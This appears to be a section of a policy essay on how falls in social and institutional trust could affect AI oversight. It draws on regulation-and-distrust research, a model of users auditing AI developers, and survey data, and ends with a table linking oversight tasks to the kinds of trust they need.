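Much of this disagreement may come from treating two kinds of distrust as one. Some distrustful people want to see the audit, and they make oversight stronger. Others assume that every audit is a fraud, so a company gains nothing with them by passing an honest one. If AI produces more people in the second group, it will damage oversight, but through their loss of trust in institutions rather than in other citizens.

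### Why distrustful people ask for more rules

Low trust between people may even increase the demand for regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found more regulation where fewer people said that most people can be trusted. Differences in trust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Within countries, people who distrusted others were also more likely to want the government to take more responsibility and to think competition is harmful.

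The researchers wanted to explain why people in badly governed countries ask for more government. In their model, families raise children to be either civic or uncivic. Uncivic people who start a business harm everyone else, for example by polluting, while civic people do no harm. Voters choose whether to require permits for new businesses. Officials cannot tell who will pollute, so civic officials refuse every application and uncivic officials sell permits for bribes, which only uncivic applicants are willing to pay.

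Suppose that everyone is uncivic, that a business produces between 0 and 1, and that each does harm worth 2. Without permits, everyone starts a business. Average output is 0.5, so society ends up with

0.5 − 2 = −1.5

With permits, officials make the most money by charging a bribe of 0.5, which only the more productive half of applicants will pay. Those businesses produce 0.75 on average, so society gets

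0.5 × (0.75 − 2) = −0.625

Corrupt regulation does less than half the damage of no regulation because it keeps out half of the polluters. A complete ban would give 0, so voters want even stricter rules than the ones they have. With these numbers, voters prefer permits to a free market whenever fewer than about 73% of people are civic.

A country can stay honest and lightly regulated for generations, or dishonest and heavily regulated. Where officials sell permits, uncivic people can buy their way into business and collect bribes, so parents have a reason to bring up uncivic children. That reason disappears where everyone is civic, because nobody needs permits and there are no bribes to collect.

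In the case of AI, the harmful businesses would be companies that release unsafe AI systems. The model implies that a distrustful public might support a licensing agency even if it expected the agency to be corrupt. Such an agency might license the applicants who can afford the bribe, which in AI would be the largest developers. The law the public asked for could then look strict but provide very little oversight.

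The evidence for the model has several weaknesses. Aghion and colleagues describe it as consistent with distrust causing regulation, not as proof, and the correlation disappears among poor countries. Differences in trust account for only about a tenth of the variation in employment rules, and Finland, Norway and Sweden do not fit the pattern. The number of steps needed to open a business measures how much paperwork a state demands, not whether its inspectors can find a fault in a complicated product, which is the hard part of overseeing AI.

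The model is also a reason to be careful about abolishing rules. Aghion and colleagues predict that if a country with few civic people lifts its controls, corruption and demand for control will rise and trust will fall further. They report that surveys in formerly socialist countries support this.

Public opinion on AI resembles the distrustful case in some ways. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people were more wary of AI than impressed by it, and also distrusted the executives who promote it. The OECD survey mentioned earlier found that many people also doubt their government will regulate new technologies adequately. Such doubts need not reduce support for regulation, because people may want a regulator they only half trust if they trust the companies even less.

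### What happens when users stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how users can keep AI developers honest. It defines trust as checking less often. A user deals with the same developer for several rounds, deciding each time whether to use the system and whether to pay to check it. The developer either pays for safety or saves the money and risks a fine. Over time, users and developers copy whatever has worked well for others.

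One of their examples has ten rounds. A developer earns 4 in each round in which someone uses its system. Safety costs 0.5 a round, and the fine for an unsafe system is only 0.1. If every user trusts completely and never checks, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round and an unsafe one 3.9, so being unsafe is more profitable. A user who checks will drop an unsafe system after one round, so its developer earns 3.9 once instead of ten times, an average of 0.39 a round.

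These payoffs can be used to work out how many checkers it takes. If a share k of users check and the rest never do, an unsafe developer earns

3.9 × (1 − k) + 0.39 × k = 3.9 − 3.51k

This falls below 3.5 when k exceeds about 0.11. Roughly one careful user in nine is therefore enough to make safety worthwhile, even though the fine alone is far too small to do so.

It is hard to keep that one user in nine checking. Once systems are safe, users who pay for checks do worse than those who don't, so they stop, and developers can again profit from unsafe systems. In the simulation, developers still settled on safe systems when checks were cheap. When a check cost 0.5, they swung between safe and unsafe systems. When it cost 1, most users eventually gave up on AI, and most of the systems offered were unsafe. A fine larger than the cost of safety largely solves the problem. With a fine of 1, an unsafe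 developer earns at most 3 a round, while a safe one still earns 3.5.

The model by Bashir and colleagues supports the conclusion that users' checks can make up for weak penalties when checking is easy. It cannot show that watchful users also keep regulators effective, because it represents regulation as a fixed fine and includes no regulator who could become lazy or corrupt.

Generalized trust plays no part in this, because users who check protect those who don't, whether or not the two groups trust each other. But hardly anyone can check a frontier AI system for, say, the ability to help with a cyberattack. An auditor has to do it and publish the result, so that everyone else can check with very little effort. People can use the result only if they trust the auditor, so the model's favourable case depends on institutional trust.

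### Obeying rules and accepting defeat

Some policies work only if millions of people cooperate voluntarily. In a March 2025 survey, Silver and colleagues found that 78% of Americans who trust others said they would conserve water or electricity if public officials asked them to, compared with 64% of those who do not. This 14-point gap is large enough to matter in a drought, but part of it may reflect trust in the officials, since trusting Americans also have more confidence in the police, the news media and the federal government. People also often overstate how well they would behave.

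Most AI oversight does not need this kind of mass cooperation. The EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to a small number of companies, and the Commission can fine them if they disobey. Voluntary cooperation matters more for rules and requests aimed at ordinary users, such as to report harmful chatbot answers or label AI-made pictures. Nobody can inspect every phone, and people may not comply if they expect others not to.

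Accepting a political defeat requires more trust than obeying a regulation, because a party that gives up power has to believe that its opponents will let it compete again. Warren summarizes research by Ronald Inglehart, who concluded from surveys in 41 countries that stable democracies depend on people trusting each other and being satisfied with their lives. Trust in particular institutions and leaders mattered much less. Inglehart also found that trust between people and life satisfaction were both closely related to economic development, so wealth may explain part of the pattern.

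If Inglehart is right, a large enough fall in generalized trust would threaten AI oversight by threatening democratic government as a whole. The fall would probably have to be very large, because trust between Americans declined for decades before chatbots existed and governments still changed after elections, though not always peacefully.

AI could also make defeat harder to accept by making the result harder to check. Someone who loses a vote on a new data centre can count the hands. If officials use an AI system to determine what the town wants from everyone's comments, the losers have no simple way to check that it counted their comments fairly. Officials could avoid this by using AI to help people understand the proposal and leaving the decision to a vote.

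Agreements between countries also need public support. Pew Research Center's *People who trust others tend to support international cooperation* reports that 78% of Germans who trust most people had a favourable view of the EU in 2025, compared with 51% of those who do not. Among the Dutch, the figures for NATO were 71% and 48%. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for age, education, gender and political ideology. In France it appeared on both the left and the right.

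These gaps are wider than those for most neighbourly behaviour. This is surprising, because lending a neighbour a key seems more closely related to trust in strangers than an opinion about NATO does. People may think about foreign countries much as they think about strangers, or some may be more optimistic about everything. Even if trust is the cause, a moderate fall in trust would have a small effect. If the share of Germans who trust others dropped by 4 percentage points, support for the EU would fall by about 0.04 × 27, or 1.1 points. That would hardly endanger the AI Act, though it might matter in a close referendum on a treaty.

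### Which kinds of oversight need which kind of trust

The table lists what each task seems to require. The entries are judgements based on the arguments and evidence above, because nobody has measured how a change in generalized trust affects any of these tasks.

| Task | Trust it mainly needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a model or fining its maker | Neither | The law gives officials the power to demand access and payment |
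| Testing a chatbot's answers oneself | Neither | The user sees the result directly |
| Taking a company to court | Institutional | The person suing has to expect a fair hearing |
| Acting on an audit or a news report | Institutional | Readers cannot repeat the work |
| Reporting wrongdoing from inside a company | Institutional, and generalized if documents prove little | The witness needs protection, and others may have only the witness's word |
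| Campaigning for a new law | Generalized, unless an organization can replace it | People join when they expect strangers to join |
| Following rules that nobody can enforce | Generalized | People cooperate when they expect others to |
| Accepting a law after opposing it | Both | The losers need a fair procedure and opponents who will respect it next time |

The tasks that need neither kind of trust are among the most powerful, but officials can carry them out only after a legislature has passed a law and funded inspectors. A fall in generalized trust should therefore do more harm where people are still trying to get rules passed than where regulators already have their powers. In late 2026, it would be a bigger problem for AI oversight in the United States, where the main federal bills are still proposals, than in the European Union. European regulators would still face some risk, because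 legislatures can withdraw their powers.
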